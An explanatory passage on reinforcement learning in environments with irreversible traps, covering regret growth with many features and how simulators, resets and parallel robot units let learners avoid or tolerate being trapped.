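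Progress can be extremely slow when many features determine which states are similar. With n features, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten.

### Simulators, resets and parallel units

A simulator lets a learner study a trap without entering it. If the simulator can produce an outcome for any state and action on request, the learner can get data on every state-action pair. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) calculates how many samples are enough, including for environments with an infinite diameter. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner acts in the real environment but can ask to see what a policy it chooses would lead to.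 In a large class of environments with traps, the number of simulated steps it needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

The simulator has to represent the traps correctly, and Kosoy warns that it may miss details of the physical world. Even within a simulator, it can be hard to tell whether a state is a trap. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) save the complete state of a simulated robot task, search for a way back to the start, and then restore the saved state. They label a state irreversible if the search fails, but the search may have missed a way back.

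Resets make a trap temporary. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trapping the learner. Without resets, the learner has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still being free after 10,000 steps. With a reset every 100 steps, about 10 of the 100 episodes end in the trap, and the learner can use the other episodes to improve.

Shaik and Venkataraman measured this difference with a simulated robot arm that moves an object on a table. As they moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent for learners without resets. It stayed at zero for learners with resets, and also for learners without resets when a shelf below the edge kept fallen objects within reach, although just as many objects fell off the table. Irreversibility, rather than the difficulty of the task, therefore explains the failures.

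A run can be reset only if someone outside it can put everything back, which is possible when an object has been moved off a table but not when a patient has died in surgery.

With several similar units, some can take risks for the others. In the two-bit example, two machines in the same world are enough, because each can read a different bit. A company with 10,000 robots could test an unknown manoeuvre on 300 of them. If none of the 300 gets stuck, then by the rule of three the risk is below about 1 percent per use, with 95 percent confidence. A 1 percent risk would still trap 63 percent of the robots within a hundred uses, so a manoeuvre they repeat daily needs a much larger test.

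The company must also accept losing some robots. If a choice affects all 10,000 robots at once, such as an irreversible change to a network they share, the company has only one unit to test.
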